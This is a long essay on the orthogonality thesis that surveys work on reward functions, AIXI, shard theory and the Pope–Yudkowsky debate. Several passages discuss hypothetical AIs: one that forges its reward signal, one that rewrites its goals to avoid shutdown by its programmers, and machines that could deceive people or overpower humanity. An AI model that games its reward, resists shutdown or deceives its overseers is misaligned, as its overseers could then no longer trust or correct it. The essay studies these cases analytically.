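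Simple reward functions can't rank both "always go to the kitchen" and "always go to the attic" above the other two policies. With the discount factor of 0.5 used here, the average value of those two policies always equals three-quarters of the value of staying put plus one-quarter of the value of changing rooms, so they can't both be better than both alternatives. Yet a robot whose goal was to move exactly once would have this ranking, since staying put never moves it and constantly changing rooms moves it too many times. A reward that depended on the robot's whole history could capture this preference, so the limit applies to simple reward functions and not to rewards in general.

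Skalse and colleagues also prove a theorem about the effect of changing a reward function. Some changes, such as doubling every reward, do not affect how it ranks policies. Any change that does affect the ranking must reverse the order of at least one pair of policies, provided that neither the old nor the new function values all policies equally. The policies considered include those that choose actions at random.

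Reversing a preference need not change the best policy, though. Skalse and colleagues describe a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and gets a reward of 1 for each room it cleans. If only the attic is rewarded, cleaning the attic alone goes from being worse than cleaning the other two rooms to being better. But cleaning all three is optimal under both reward functions. So different reward functions can lead to the same behaviour, and 1,000 of them could in principle produce fewer than 1,000 kinds of behaviour.

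### AIXI and its prior

These examples involve very small worlds. AIXI, which Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, is a mathematical definition of an agent that seeks reward in any environment a computer could simulate. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, define it roughly as follows. At each step the agent takes an action and receives a percept, which consists of an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. Each possible environment, written ν, assigns probabilities to the percepts that follow from the agent's actions. AIXI starts with a weighted mixture of all such environments:

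ξ(percepts | actions) = Σ 2^(−K(ν)) × ν(percepts | actions)

The sum runs over every environment ν, and K(ν) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. An environment with a 10-bit description gets a weight of 1/1,024, while one with a 20-bit description gets about a millionth, so AIXI's prior favours simple worlds. As percepts arrive, the environments that predicted them well gain weight. AIXI then chooses its next action by the formula

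aₜ = argmax E[γₜrₜ + γₜ₊₁rₜ₊₁ + …]

Here "argmax" gives the action that makes the quantity in brackets largest, and E is the expected value under the updated mixture, assuming AIXI keeps choosing the best actions. The γ terms are the weights on earlier and later rewards.

Reward enters this formula only as a number that arrives with each observation. The formula is the same whether that number counts paperclips or patients cured, so AIXI is by definition a general learner whose reward can be replaced. Nobody can build AIXI, because no computer could carry out the calculation. *The Foundations of Deep Learning with a Path Towards General Intelligence* (Özkural, 2018) points out that Solomonoff induction, the prediction method AIXI relies on, takes time that in the worst case grows exponentially with the length of the programs involved. Any practical system would have to approximate AIXI.

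AIXI's behaviour also depends heavily on its prior, which weights programs by length. A program's length depends on the reference computer that runs it, so choosing a different computer changes the weights. For pure prediction this matters little, because it changes the total number of errors only by a constant. Leike and Hutter show that AIXI has no such guarantee. AIXI's actions affect what evidence it receives, whereas a predictor receives the same data whatever it predicts.

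Their main example is a "dogmatic prior", which can be built for any policy that a computer could follow, such as never leaving a charging dock. This prior gives most of its weight to an environment that matches the ordinary mixture as long as the agent stays in the dock, but gives 0 reward forever if it leaves. An agent that stays never gets evidence against this environment, because the environment and the ordinary mixture make the same predictions for such an agent. If the prior gives this environment a probability of 10/11 and the ordinary mixture 1/11, the expected value of leaving is at most 1/11, or about 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1. AIXI will stay in the dock for as long as it expects staying to be worth more than that.

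They also construct an indifference prior for an agent with a fixed lifespan. This prior works as if the agent's actions were scrambled before they took effect, with every possible scrambling equally likely. The agent's choices then make no difference to what it expects, so every policy is optimal.

A designer who chooses an AIXI's reward therefore has not settled how it will behave. Two AIXIs could pursue the same reward and still act very differently if one had a false belief about how to get it, and an observer might well conclude that this one simply wanted to stay in its dock. However, these priors are extreme cases that Leike and Hutter constructed to cause problems, and they call the reference computer behind the indifference prior unnatural.

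More exploration can alleviate the problem. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) gives the example of Thompson sampling, in which the agent picks a hypothesis at random, in proportion to how likely it thinks each one is, and acts for a while as though it were true. With the probabilities above, the docked agent would pick the ordinary mixture about once in 11 draws. It could then leave the dock and discover that nothing terrible happens, but if the threat were real, leaving would ruin the agent.

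### Armstrong's argument for orthogonality

In *General purpose intelligence*, Armstrong begins his argument for the orthogonality thesis with AIXI. He considers the thesis trivially true for an AI with an explicit utility function in its program, since a programmer could replace that function with another. Neural networks and humans are harder cases because they have no clear, separate utility function.

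He starts with measurable goals. One can turn any such goal into a reward signal by rewarding the agent for progress towards it, and AIXI works with any reward signal. This gives a highly intelligent agent for every measurable goal, but only in theory.

Armstrong gets to agents that could physically exist by imagining a super-agent with AIXI's impossible resources and some goal G. Its task is to design an AI that could run in our universe and would achieve G. If it succeeds, the AI it designs is a physically possible agent with high intelligence and the goal G. It doesn't matter that the super-agent couldn't exist, because the argument only requires that the AI it designs could.

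Anyone who denies the thesis must therefore say that for some G even this designer would fail. Armstrong points out other surprising consequences of the denial. A human society that worked on the problem for a million years, with huge resources, would also have to fail. No pattern of reinforcement learning could train such an agent, and no evolutionary pressure could produce one. Even a rich society highly motivated to achieve G could not do so, because Armstrong counts the society itself as an intelligent system with that goal. He thinks this last consequence contradicts everything we know about human nature.

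He also suggests ways to build such agents. In one, a program checks whether a second program is making progress towards G and punishes it if not, like a man holding a gun to its head. The second program needs to be intelligent and to value its own survival. A person threatened this way would put great effort into filling in forms or solving equations, and the gun would not make him any less intelligent. Armstrong expects that a human-like program would soon adopt the imposed goals as its own, and compares this to hostages developing Stockholm syndrome.

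Another of Armstrong's designs uses an oracle, a superintelligent AI that only answers questions. A human-level AI with goal G could ask the oracle what each of its options would lead to and choose the one that best serves G. Together they would amount to a superintelligence with goal G. Any superintelligence must be able to predict the consequences of its actions, and Armstrong finds it implausible that only agents with certain goals could have this skill. Bostrom likewise writes that intelligent search for plans "can be performed in the service of any goal".

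The super-agent story makes the claim that no efficient agent could have goal G look far-fetched, but doesn't refute it. The story shows that such an agent is possible if the super-agent can design one, and someone who accepts the claim will say that the super-agent can't. The oracle argument seems stronger because it describes a mechanism, so a critic has to explain which part of it would fail.

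These agents may also not have the goals in question. Yudkowsky's AIXI-tl example also applies to AIXI. An AIXI rewarded for making paperclips pursues its reward signal, and nothing in that goal would stop it from forging the signal. Likewise, the threatened program makes paperclips only to survive. Armstrong uses a looser definition, on which an agent has a goal if it brings about similar outcomes from very different starting positions. By that definition, the pair of programs has the goal of making paperclips even if neither wants paperclips for their own sake. This definition is enough if we only want to know whether the world could fill up with paperclips, but we couldn't use it to predict what the threatened program would do if it found a way to take the gun.

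Armstrong doesn't claim to have proved the thesis for AIs that people could build, although he thinks his arguments make it more likely. He expects real developers to use methods that aim at a narrow range of possible goals. He thinks the thesis is mainly a warning to them that high intelligence does not guarantee good goals.

### How rewards affect what a learner knows

A designer can replace a learner's reward function without changing its learning algorithm, but the new rewards will affect what it learns as well as its goals. Suppose the wire-bending machine always takes the action with the higher estimate, and it happens to bend first. If bending is rewarded, its estimate for bending rises to 1 while its estimate for straightening is still 0, so it never straightens anything or learns what straightening is worth. A machine that is rewarded for straightening, and happens to straighten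 first, will never learn what bending is worth. The two machines began with the same algorithm and estimates, but they now differ in what they know as well as in what they do. AIXI has a similar limitation. Leike and Hutter note that it learns to predict the value of the actions it takes, but generally not of those it doesn't take.

Some rewards may not lead to general intelligence. A learner rewarded only for proving a very hard theorem might never happen to find a proof, and so would never receive a reward to learn from. One rewarded for sitting still would have little reason to learn chemistry. Cannell points to a large literature showing that curiosity is important to what machine-learning systems can do, and Byrnes more or less agrees. A designer could therefore add a reward for discovering new things, but the trained model might then come to value discovery for its own sake, alongside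 the goal the designer intended, such as making paperclips. If a machine has to learn everything by pursuing rewards, the range of goals it can combine with high intelligence is probably narrower than the range of reward functions one could write.

A designer might avoid this problem by letting the machine learn about the world first and choosing its reward afterwards. *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards* (2021) sets out mathematics for doing this. It expresses the value of each action under a given policy as a product,

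Q = Mr

where r lists the reward for each action in each situation. M records how often each of those actions will occur in future, with later occurrences discounted, given the action the agent takes now.

For the wire machine under the policy "always bend", bending now leads to a discounted total of 10 bends and no straightenings. Straightening now and bending from then on leads to a discounted total of 1 straightening and 9 bends. If the reward is 1 per bend, these options are worth 10 and 9, the same values the machine reached by trial and error. If the owner rewards straightening instead, the same counts give values of 0 and 1, so straightening is now the better move. The machine can calculate this without new experience, because M describes only what follows from its actions. Similarly, a chemist can use the same knowledge to make medicines or poisons.

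Knowledge and goals can therefore be separated, even if the learner needed curiosity or some other reward to acquire the knowledge. This means the argument still partly holds. A designer may be unable to produce a general intelligence from an arbitrary reward function, but may still be able to give a different goal to a general intelligence that already exists.

### Rewards and the goals that learners acquire

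The formal results describe what would earn the most reward, but not what a trained model will want. Suppose the lever for bending wire has always been on the left, and the machine now presses it every minute. It might want paperclips, or to press the lever on the left, or to receive reward. Each of these goals would have led to the same actions and rewards throughout training, so the rewards alone can't have selected among them. The machine's prior and the details of its experience would have to determine which goal it learned. An observer could begin to tell the goals apart by moving the lever to the right.

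Learners also often fail to find the policy that earns the most reward. Skalse and colleagues call this a well-known issue and warn that better training can suddenly produce very different behaviour. They cite an experiment with Half-Cheetah, a simulated running creature often used to test learning algorithms. It learned to cartwheel, which scored so far above previous results that it broke the simulator. The reward function was for fast movement, and it had seemed to reward only running because earlier learners had not found anything better.

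Byrnes concludes that "perfect inner alignment is a pipe dream", where inner alignment means a match between the goal designers train for and the goal the trained model acquires. He recommends judging the whole procedure, including the training environment, by whether it produces a goal we want.

This weakens the idea that a designer can choose any goal and install it through the reward function, because the learner's experience also helps determine what it wants. Byrnes's 1,000 machines might have more in common than we would expect from their rewards if they all learned about the world from the same human books and conversations. But none of this restores a fixed link between intelligence and goals. If anything, it loosens the link, because accidents of training can give a machine goals that nobody chose. Armstrong makes a similar point when he asks why errors in building an AI should narrow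 the range of possible goals when they could just as easily widen it.

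## The view that a learner trained on human experience becomes human-like

The 1,000 machines that Byrnes imagines differ in their rewards, but Cannell puts more weight on what a machine learns from. In *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* he wrote that a universal learner becomes a visual system if it is trained on images, a speech recogniser if it is trained on speech, a game player if it is trained on Atari games, and something like a human mind if it lives in something like a human body. He added that many different learning algorithms develop features like those of the cortex when they learn from suitable sensory data, which suggests that the data matters more than the details of the algorithm. He therefore expected that AIs trained on much the same data as people could end up with similar minds.

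Most of these examples concern skills. The Atari player also has something like a goal, a high score, but that comes from the researchers' decision to reward high scores, not from the pictures on the screen. The human body likewise has built-in reward circuits that make food pleasant and burns painful. For Cannell's argument to cover goals, either the machine's rewards must resemble ours or its data must somehow make up for the difference.

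Cannell said only that this could happen "by default", and he thought developers would still have to solve the value learning problem, which is how to get a machine to acquire the values we want. He proposed raising AIs in simulated worlds, starting with worlds that contain no computers, and keeping them unaware that they were in a simulation. Researchers would log the AIs' thoughts and move a design to a more realistic world only if it had done well in a simpler one. He probably did not think human data guaranteed good values, since he proposed these precautions.

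### How simple rewards could lead to complex values

The argument is stronger if people get most of their values from experience. Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, gives a reason to think they do in *Human values and biases are inaccessible to the genome* (2022). He starts with engineers who want to build an AI that values trees. The AI will probably learn a concept of a tree much like ours. But nobody can tell before training which parts of the network will hold that concept, so nobody can write a program in advance that reads the AI's estimate of how many trees there are.

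Turner argues that evolution faced the same obstacle. Just as a mouse's genome can't connect the learned concept of a bird to running away, a human genome can't specify a circuit that detects thoughts about death and makes them frightening. The same goes for thoughts about one's family, being cheated, or another person's status. Even if the instructions for a "thinking about death" detector were short enough to fit in the genome, there would be no known place to connect it.

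The genome could still connect a crude detector for cute faces, like the mouse's blob detector, to cells in the retina and have it trigger a reward. Turner concludes that the genome hard-codes fairly simple machinery, from which complex values develop during life. He doesn't deny that genes shape the whole adult brain indirectly, much as an engineer's code and choice of data shape a trained network.

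One possible reply is that concepts might form in predictable places. If the brain always learns edges in one area and shapes in the next, its concept of a person might always form at a certain distance from both. Turner answers that people who are blind from birth develop a very different layout. A circuit wired to the usual place would miss the concept, and blind people would lose whatever concern for others depended on that circuit. After a discussion with a colleague, he estimated a chance of about 8% that the genome has access to several interesting mental events of this kind, then lowered it to 3%. In October 2024 he raised it to 30%, because researchers had found a way to confine some of what an artificial network learns to a chosen part of it. He doesn't know whether the brain does anything similar, but he now thinks it possible.

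Cannell thinks the genome can reach learned concepts indirectly, through what he calls "correlation-guided proxy matching". In a passage that *My take on Jacob Cannell’s take on AGI safety* quotes, he suggests that an innate circuit detects something crude that tends to occur with the learned concept, and that the brain can link the circuit to the concept when both are repeatedly active at the same time. For sexual attraction, the innate circuit might respond to symmetry and roughly human shapes. A commenter on Turner's post compares this to imprinting, in which a hatchling becomes attached to whatever first fits a simple pattern for "mother". Another commenter suggests that the genome works through the body. Animals had systems for regulating hunger long before they had brains that could model the world, so the genome can make "not being hungry" a goal and leave the brain to learn which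 things are food.

These replies are compatible with Turner's view that people learn most of their complicated values, but they assign the genome a larger role in determining which learned concepts come to matter. This weakens the case that a machine trained on human experience would become human-like, because it will lack an innate face detector or a body that gets hungry unless its builders add these or equivalents.

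Experience affects some things that look innate. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two equal lines seem unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends. Segall and colleagues published tests of this illusion in 16 societies in 1966, according to a survey quoted in a comment on Turner's post. American undergraduates judged the lines equal only when one was about a fifth longer than the other, while San foragers in the Kalahari showed no measurable illusion. Segall and colleagues suggested that people acquire the illusion by growing up among the square corners of modern buildings. But this evidence is about perception, and the genome might have more influence over what people want than over how they see lines.

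Turner and Quintin Pope developed a theory of how values could grow from simple rewards. The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), where Turner was a postdoctoral researcher, summarised it in *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022). The summary describes values as influences on decisions that become active in particular contexts. Pope and Turner call these influences shards. For example, when a woman tells a joke and her friend smiles, the smile activates the reward centre in the woman's brain. Her brain then works out which thoughts led to the reward, such as deciding to see her friend or to tell the joke, and strengthens and generalises them. After many such events, she has a friendship shard, which inclines her to spend time with her friend.

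In this account, the genome has to supply only a reward for something like a smile. The woman ends up valuing the friendship, and she may still want to visit on a day when neither of them feels like smiling. Pope and Turner therefore deny that human values are an incredibly complicated set of genetically hard-coded drives. *The heritability of human values*, a critique from behaviour genetics, calls this denial a bold statement.

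If shard theory is right, a machine with a few rewards like ours and a life like ours could develop values like ours, but changing even one simple reward could have a large effect on those values. If the woman's brain had rewarded her for her friend's discomfort, the same process would have strengthened the thoughts behind a cruel remark, and she would have developed a taste for cruelty from much the same conversations.

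### Pope's objections to Yudkowsky

Yudkowsky has long argued that minds could be far more varied than human experience suggests. His essay *The Design Space of Minds-in-General* (2008) discusses ATP synthase, a molecular machine that is essentially the same in animals, plants and bacteria because evolution rarely alters a gene that many others depend on. AI designs have no such shared ancestry, so two of them might have much less in common than two living things do. He also wrote there that for almost any consistent property you can imagine, at least one possible mind has it. In a 2023 interview on the Bankless podcast, he compared the space of possible minds to a giant sphere, with every human in one tiny corner.

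Pope (2023), in *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, calls it extremely misleading to picture the space of possible minds as a sphere. He argues that real examples of almost anything complicated occupy only a small and oddly shaped part of the space of possibilities. For example, a greyscale image of 100 by 100 pixels is a list of 10,000 numbers. Nearly every such list looks like television static, and photographs of real things make up a minute fraction of them. Pope expects the same of minds, so we can infer little from the size of the whole space about the minds that people are likely to build.

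Pope gives three reasons to expect those minds to be fairly similar to ours. The first is that few learning methods work. Most of the many that researchers have tried, including simulated evolution and networks that edit themselves, did not work very well. The leading method in 2023 was to train a network mainly to predict its data and then add a relatively small amount of reinforcement learning, which he thinks is roughly what the brain does. The second reason is that similar training produces similar networks. Researchers have joined parts of separately trained networks into one that works, and have trained an image classifier with nearly 30 million parameters by adjusting only 40 numbers. The third is that most of the data comes from human writing.

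Pope concludes from this that humans may be spread widely across the range of near-future minds, rather than clustered in one small part of it, because people's lives differ a great deal while developers train most powerful AIs on much the same text.

The experiment with 40 numbers gives less support than it seems to. Even with only two settings each, 40 numbers would allow 2⁴⁰ combinations, or about 1.1 trillion. The networks might also be alike in most respects but differ in the one that matters. A classifier that labels every picture correctly and one that always gives the wrong label need nearly the same information about what cats and dogs look like. Pope claims that similar training setups produce similar networks, but we can't infer from this how much two networks would differ if their developers rewarded opposite things.

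Pope also disputes the idea that a training method should work equally well for any goal. Yudkowsky had given the example of an AI told to make a copy of a strawberry that is identical at the cellular level, without destroying the world. Pope replies that nobody could raise a child to care only about copying a strawberry. In deep learning, he says, how easily developers can instil a behaviour depends roughly on how many examples of it they have. There are almost no examples of people duplicating strawberries, but many of people acting on ordinary human values. He would therefore train an AI on broad goals such as following instructions, and then direct it to copy the strawberry.

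This is a good objection to the view that a designer could in practice choose any goal with equal ease. It does not refute the orthogonality thesis, which concerns only which minds are possible. Training on human experience also makes some bad goals easier to instil, because human writing contains many examples of people who seek revenge, cheat their business partners or want to rule their neighbours. A machine could resemble us closely and have one of these goals.

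Pope also objects to Yudkowsky's argument from evolution. Yudkowsky often points out that evolution selected humans for passing on their genes, yet people want other things, such as ice cream. He takes this as a warning that an AI may not want what its developers trained it for. Pope replies that evolution acts on the genome, which sets up a person's learning machinery and rewards, and cannot directly adjust what the person learns. Our ancestors didn't have the concept of genetic fitness, so evolution could not have favoured rewards that made them value it. He compares this to trying to land a plane at a particular airport when you can influence only the shape of its fuselage at take-off. AI training, he argues, adjusts the trained model directly, and the model will presumably have a concept of human values during training.

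Pope argues that a child wants more ice cream because her brain rewarded her for eating it. She is a newly trained learner, not a prehistoric hunter moved into a modern environment. He concludes that developers should avoid rewarding an AI for bad actions. He admits that this isn't easy, because developers often use learned reward functions that nobody fully understands.

Pope is right that a person's lifetime is a closer parallel to AI training than evolution is. His objection to judging what AI training can do from evolution's failures also applies to evolution's successes, so it counts against Cannell's argument that engineers could probably produce a paperclip maker because evolution produced creatures that multiply.

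### One learning algorithm, many trained models

In *My take on Jacob Cannell’s take on AGI safety*, Byrnes names two opposing schools of thought. The "Giant Universe" school holds that general intelligence could come from a vast range of algorithms, and that every human mind falls within a tiny part of that range. The "Unique Solution" school holds that learning, planning and inventing together form a problem that may have only one natural, practical solution, in which case future AI algorithms should resemble the brain's.

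Byrnes thinks both can be right, because the first is about possible algorithms and the second is about practical ones. A program that simulated all of animal evolution might eventually produce general intelligence, but it would take far too much computation to run.

As evidence for a unique solution, Byrnes cites methods that AI researchers devised and later found in the brain, although he calls the examples controversial. One is self-supervised learning, in which a system improves by predicting what it will sense next and correcting its errors. Pope likewise stresses that the developers of language models were mostly looking for whatever worked on language, not trying to copy the brain. But Byrnes points out that AI researchers took some basic features of deep learning, including networks with adjustable connections, from neuroscience. These shared features are therefore weaker evidence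 that two independent searches arrived at the same answer.

Cannell also supports his belief in a unique solution by arguing that the brain is already close to several theoretical limits on efficiency. Byrnes takes no firm position on that claim, but he asks why a very different algorithm couldn't approach the same limits.

Byrnes still expects trained models to vary as widely as their rewards. Pope expects less variety because he thinks differences in the learning process matter less than differences in the data, which is much more complex. Cannell's estimate that the adult mind is 99.999% a product of culture suggests a similar conclusion.

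However, a small amount of information can have a large effect on goals. Suppose a chess program has learned from millions of games how each move changes its chances of winning. A programmer can make it play to lose by changing a single bit, so that it picks the move with the lowest chance of winning instead of the highest. This leaves almost everything it has learned about chess unchanged. Culture could therefore supply nearly all the information in a mind while a few simple rewards determined what the mind used it for.

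Pope could reply that developers do not want to reverse their machines' goals, and that a language model picks up human habits from its data before anyone gives it a reward. But a model might learn about people's values from that data without coming to share them.

### Knowing values and holding them

Suppose a widow tells her life story to two people over a year of weekly dinners. Both learn that she misses her son in Canada, feels guilty about a quarrel with her sister, and trusts anyone who knew her husband's choir. One is a friend, who phones on the anniversary of her husband's death and encourages her to write to her sister. The other is a con artist, who says he once sang with the choir and offers her an investment. The two could do equally well on a test of what she values.

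We can describe the difference with a simple formula. Suppose each of them values an action at

money gained + w × (change in the widow's welfare)

where w measures how much they care about her. The investment would earn the seller £5,000 and cost her £20,000, and both of them know this. If the friend has a w of 0.5, selling it is worth 5,000 − 10,000 = −£5,000 to him, so he doesn't. The con artist has a w of 0, so it is worth £5,000 to him. More conversations with the widow would make their estimates of her losses more accurate, but needn't change w. A better estimate might even help the con artist, because he would know how much he could take before she became suspicious.

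An AI that has read everything people have written would probably know that people hate being deceived, and it could use that knowledge to be honest or to deceive them more skilfully. Turner's example of the trees shows why the knowledge doesn't automatically help designers. Even if the AI has an excellent concept of human welfare, designers still have to find that concept and make the AI care about it.

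A defender of the human-like view could object that language models do more than read about people, because learning to continue human writing involves practising what people would say, including what a kind person would say. This training may give a model dispositions as well as facts, just as children pick up their parents' manners by copying them. People also learn many of their values through language, so a model that learns from language may learn some of those values in the same way.

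The difficulty with this view is that human writing includes the words of con artists as well as friends. Pope reports that when someone tells a language model it can influence its future training data, the model chooses text according to the prompt, apparently playing whichever role the prompt describes, rather than simply choosing the text that would be easiest to predict. He argues from this that these models don't want to predict text well, even though they were trained to. Similarly, the brain constantly predicts what it is about to see, yet people don't sit in dark rooms to make this easier. (He later granted that he had slightly overstated the point about humans.) But if a model can become very good at prediction without wanting to predict, it could also become very good at describing human values without wanting what people want. A model that learns to imitate people can play many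 human roles, and developers have to make it play one of them reliably.

Cannell's later proposals also treat human-like goals as something designers must arrange. In his replies to Byrnes in *My take on Jacob Cannell’s take on AGI safety*, he says that human altruism probably depends on innate social instincts, and that much of the remaining research is working out how to give AIs similar instincts. He has also suggested turning knowledge into goals by finding the parts of a trained AI that represent other people and what they want, then using those parts to guide the training of the next AI. Byrnes thinks this is worth trying but sees no strong reason to believe it will work.

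Cannell also proposes having an AI pursue people's empowerment, which roughly means leaving them with many future options. The AI would then not need a detailed copy of human values. Byrnes objects that such an AI wouldn't want people to use up their options on the things they care about. It might also decide that a clever system of contracts would serve people better than trust and friendship, and remove those feelings. Cannell replies that designers could set a date. An AI that wanted people to be as empowered as possible in 2048 would not mind how they used their power in 2049. Byrnes agrees that this would solve the first problem. For the second, Cannell relies on the AI learning what people enjoy in the short term and having a conservative idea of what counts as human. Its designers would again have to provide both.

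### The view since large language models

Cannell wrote in a discussion of GPT-4 that AI systems had begun to match human performance once developers trained them with similar amounts of computation. He called this the greatest validation of his 2015 article, though he also said that GPT-4 was weak at planning and creativity. His assessment, like his company's 2025 claim about a decade of AI progress, is about AI's abilities, not about whether an AI that learns as people do will share their goals.

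In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that a superintelligence would probably have dangerous, alien goals. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complain in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that the book offers little evidence for the claim in its title and relies on "vague theoretical arguments", parables and analogies. They have an interest in the outcome, since they published their essay on the website of Mechanize, an AI company whose work, they say, critics accuse of endangering the world. Even if their complaint is entirely fair, a lack of evidence for alien goals gives us no reason to expect human-like machines.

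Ben Goertzel, who has worked on artificial general intelligence for decades, makes a more direct case for human-like goals in *Why “Everyone Dies” Gets AGI All Wrong*. He accepts that a mind picked at random from all possible minds would almost certainly not care about humans, but argues that picking one at random would be bizarre and difficult. He says people will instead build "mind children" that start with some version of human values and the purpose of serving at least some humans.

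This is a good answer to anyone who treats the size of the space of minds as a probability. But it assumes that developers can give a machine human values to start with, the problem Cannell left open in 2015. Goertzel also refers only to "at least some humans", so a machine that faithfully served a dictator would meet his description.

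## The view that intelligence itself limits which goals can be held

Cannell, Pope and Goertzel all expect a machine's goals to depend on the rewards, data or instincts its developers give it. Some philosophers think the machine's intelligence would matter too. They argue that a mind able to outwit humanity could also see that some goals are not worth having, and would give them up. If they are right, a general learner that became superintelligent might not keep the goals it had after training.

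### Can a superintelligence question its own goals?

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, reduce the usual argument for existential risk to two premises. The first is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. The second is the orthogonality thesis, that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. They accept both, but only by reading "intelligence" differently in each. In the first premise it means a greater degree of the general intelligence that people have. In the second it means instrumental intelligence, the skill of finding means to a given goal. The argument is invalid because the word changes meaning between the premises.

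They compare instrumental intelligence to a foot soldier, who looks for good ways to carry out an order, and general intelligence to an army's commander, who has to keep working out what the problem is. The commander may decide to lose a battle to win the war, but that decision is still a means to victory, so the comparison doesn't show anyone revising a final goal.

The argument would be valid if "intelligence" had one meaning throughout, so Müller and Cannon try each meaning in turn. Go programs already have superhuman instrumental intelligence, but they threaten nobody because they deal only with the game. A dangerous one would have to realise that it can't win if someone turns it off, or that it could rob a bank and bribe its opponent. But a program that can reason about things outside the game should also be able to think that keeping a promise is better than breaking it, or that some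 things matter more than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon see no principled reason why such a program would consider bribery but not these ethical questions.

If "intelligence" means general intelligence throughout the argument, its defenders have to explain why a superintelligence would keep a bad goal. A person brought up to count grains of sand could ask whether this was worth doing, and stop. Müller and Cannon say that a defender of the thesis has four options. The AI might be unable to reflect on its goals, or able but unwilling. It might reflect on them but never revise them, or revise them but not act on the new ones. Müller and Cannon think each option needs a substantial new argument, because people sometimes do reflect on their goals, revise them and act on the new ones.

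Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, considers these options and rejects two immediately. An AI that could not reflect on its goals would lack an ability that people have, so it would not be superintelligent. It also could not revise its goals and then fail to act on them, because an AI's goals are what it acts to achieve. He leaves open how often it would choose to examine its final goals, which may depend on its design.

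His main answer is that reflection would rarely change a final goal, and it builds on Bostrom's argument that agents protect their goals. If a paperclip-making AI considered switching to the goal of preserving ecosystems, it would choose whichever goal led to more paperclips, which would nearly always be the old one.

The evolutionary biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why such an intelligent machine couldn't rise above its interest in paperclips. Häggström answered that a machine that did so would never have had the goal of maximising paperclips. Its real goal would have been to make paperclips until it found something worthier. This answer saves the thesis by definition, but leaves open which of the two machines a given training process would produce. Häggström later admits that his answer is a little circular, because it assumes that a mind can have a stable final goal of this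 kind.

People do seem to change their final goals. Häggström, like Bostrom, suggests that this is because we don't know precisely what our final goals are. His closest human parallel to the paperclip maker is a heroin addict who robs his mother to pay for the next dose. Dung, in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* (2024), suggests another explanation, that our final goals may be biological drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which nobody revises. (Hunger strikers refuse food, but they still get hungry.) Both explanations are possible, but neither shows that a machine that learned as people do would have a clear and fixed final goal.

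*A timing problem for instrumental convergence* disputes that rationality requires an agent to preserve its goals. Suppose the paperclip maker adopts the ecosystem goal at noon. It did everything it could to make paperclips until then, and afterward it no longer has that goal, so it never fails to pursue a goal it has. One reply is that the machine makes the switch while it still wants paperclips, and a machine that plans ahead would foresee the lost production. The argument is about what rationality requires, so it doesn't predict that machines will abandon their goals.

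It does make the story of Gandhi and the murder pill less useful. In an online discussion of *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, one of its authors grants that someone who believes an act is wrong might have a reason not to become a person who would do it. But the general argument for goal preservation can't rely on moral beliefs, because it is supposed to cover agents that have none. A paperclip maker, unlike Gandhi, need not think it wrong to abandon its goal.

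### When other agents make a new goal worthwhile

Häggström allows one important exception to his claim that goals stay fixed. In his example, a more powerful AI that cares about ecosystems captures the paperclip maker, reads its code and makes it an offer. If the paperclip maker adopts the ecosystem goal, the captor will maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips, as big as Sweden's highest mountain. If it refuses, the captor will smash it and destroy every paperclip it finds. The paperclip maker rewrites its own goal because accepting the offer leads to more paperclips.

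*An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) uses cases like this to distinguish two versions of the thesis. The strong version is that more or less any level of intelligence is compatible with more or less any final goal in every environment. The weak version is that each such pairing is possible in at least one environment. (Yudkowsky uses the same labels for a different distinction, about whether an agent with a strange goal would have to be defective.) The paperclip maker giving up its goal is a counterexample to the strong version but not to the weak one, because the machine could have kept its goal if nobody had captured it.

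Their longer example begins with a paperclip maker that reaches human-level intelligence and realises that its programmers will probably turn it off. It considers promising to look after them, but sees that it would break the promise once it was safe, and that they would know this. So it rewrites its utility function, the rule by which it ranks outcomes, to give equal weight to paperclips and to its programmers' desires.

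Changing its goal could be sensible even for a machine that cares only about paperclips. Suppose, using invented numbers, that with its original goal the machine has a 10% chance of surviving and would then make a trillion paperclips, which gives an expected 100 billion. If the new goal raised its chance of surviving to 90% but halved the number it would make if it survived, the expected total would be 450 billion.

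In the story, the AI then gives a third of the weight to the flourishing of humanity, because people outside its circle of concern would have reason to fear it. It also makes its code easier to read so that people can check that it isn't pretending. It no longer wants to overpower humanity by the time it is able to.

Miller and colleagues name three conditions that would probably hold in most such cases. The agent must expect to do better by its old goal if it adopts the new one, it must care how others will treat it, and they must be able to observe its goal at least partly, since otherwise pretending would work just as well. An AI far more powerful than everyone else would not meet the second condition, and Miller and colleagues say that orthogonality applies fully in that case. This is the kind of AI that worries people most. At the other extreme, fierce competition among equals could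 make agents give up nearly everything they originally wanted. They would converge on goals that help them survive, which need not be good for humans.

### Would a universal learner discover morality and follow it?

Häggström's paperclip maker judges goals only by its own standard. Müller and Cannon's Go program might do better if there were a standard that didn't depend on what anyone wanted. Häggström agrees that the program could consider the claim that killing all humans has negative utility. But intelligence also involves rejecting false claims, and a more intelligent machine is less likely to conclude that the moon is made of green cheese. If "negative utility" means fewer wins at Go, and killing everyone wouldn't change the number of wins, the program would be right to reject the claim.

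Moral realists hold that some moral claims are true whatever anyone wants. If so, a universal learner might discover them much as it discovers chemistry. In the 2015 comments on Cannell's article, a reader who doubted that anyone could in practice build a paperclip maker made a simple argument of this kind. In the reader's example, a person has told an AI 100 billion things, all verified as at least 99.999% likely to be true, and now says it would be good for the AI to stop making paperclips. The reader argued that the AI would almost certainly believe this and would therefore stop.

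Another commenter pointed out that a record of accuracy doesn't rule out deception, since a swindler could easily produce 100 billion true statements in order to profit from one lie. Even if the AI believes the claim, its response depends on what "good for you" means. If it means that stopping now will lead to more paperclips later, perhaps because the machinery is about to catch fire, the AI would stop, but its goal would still be to make paperclips. If it means that stopping is morally right, the AI also needs a reason to care about what is right.

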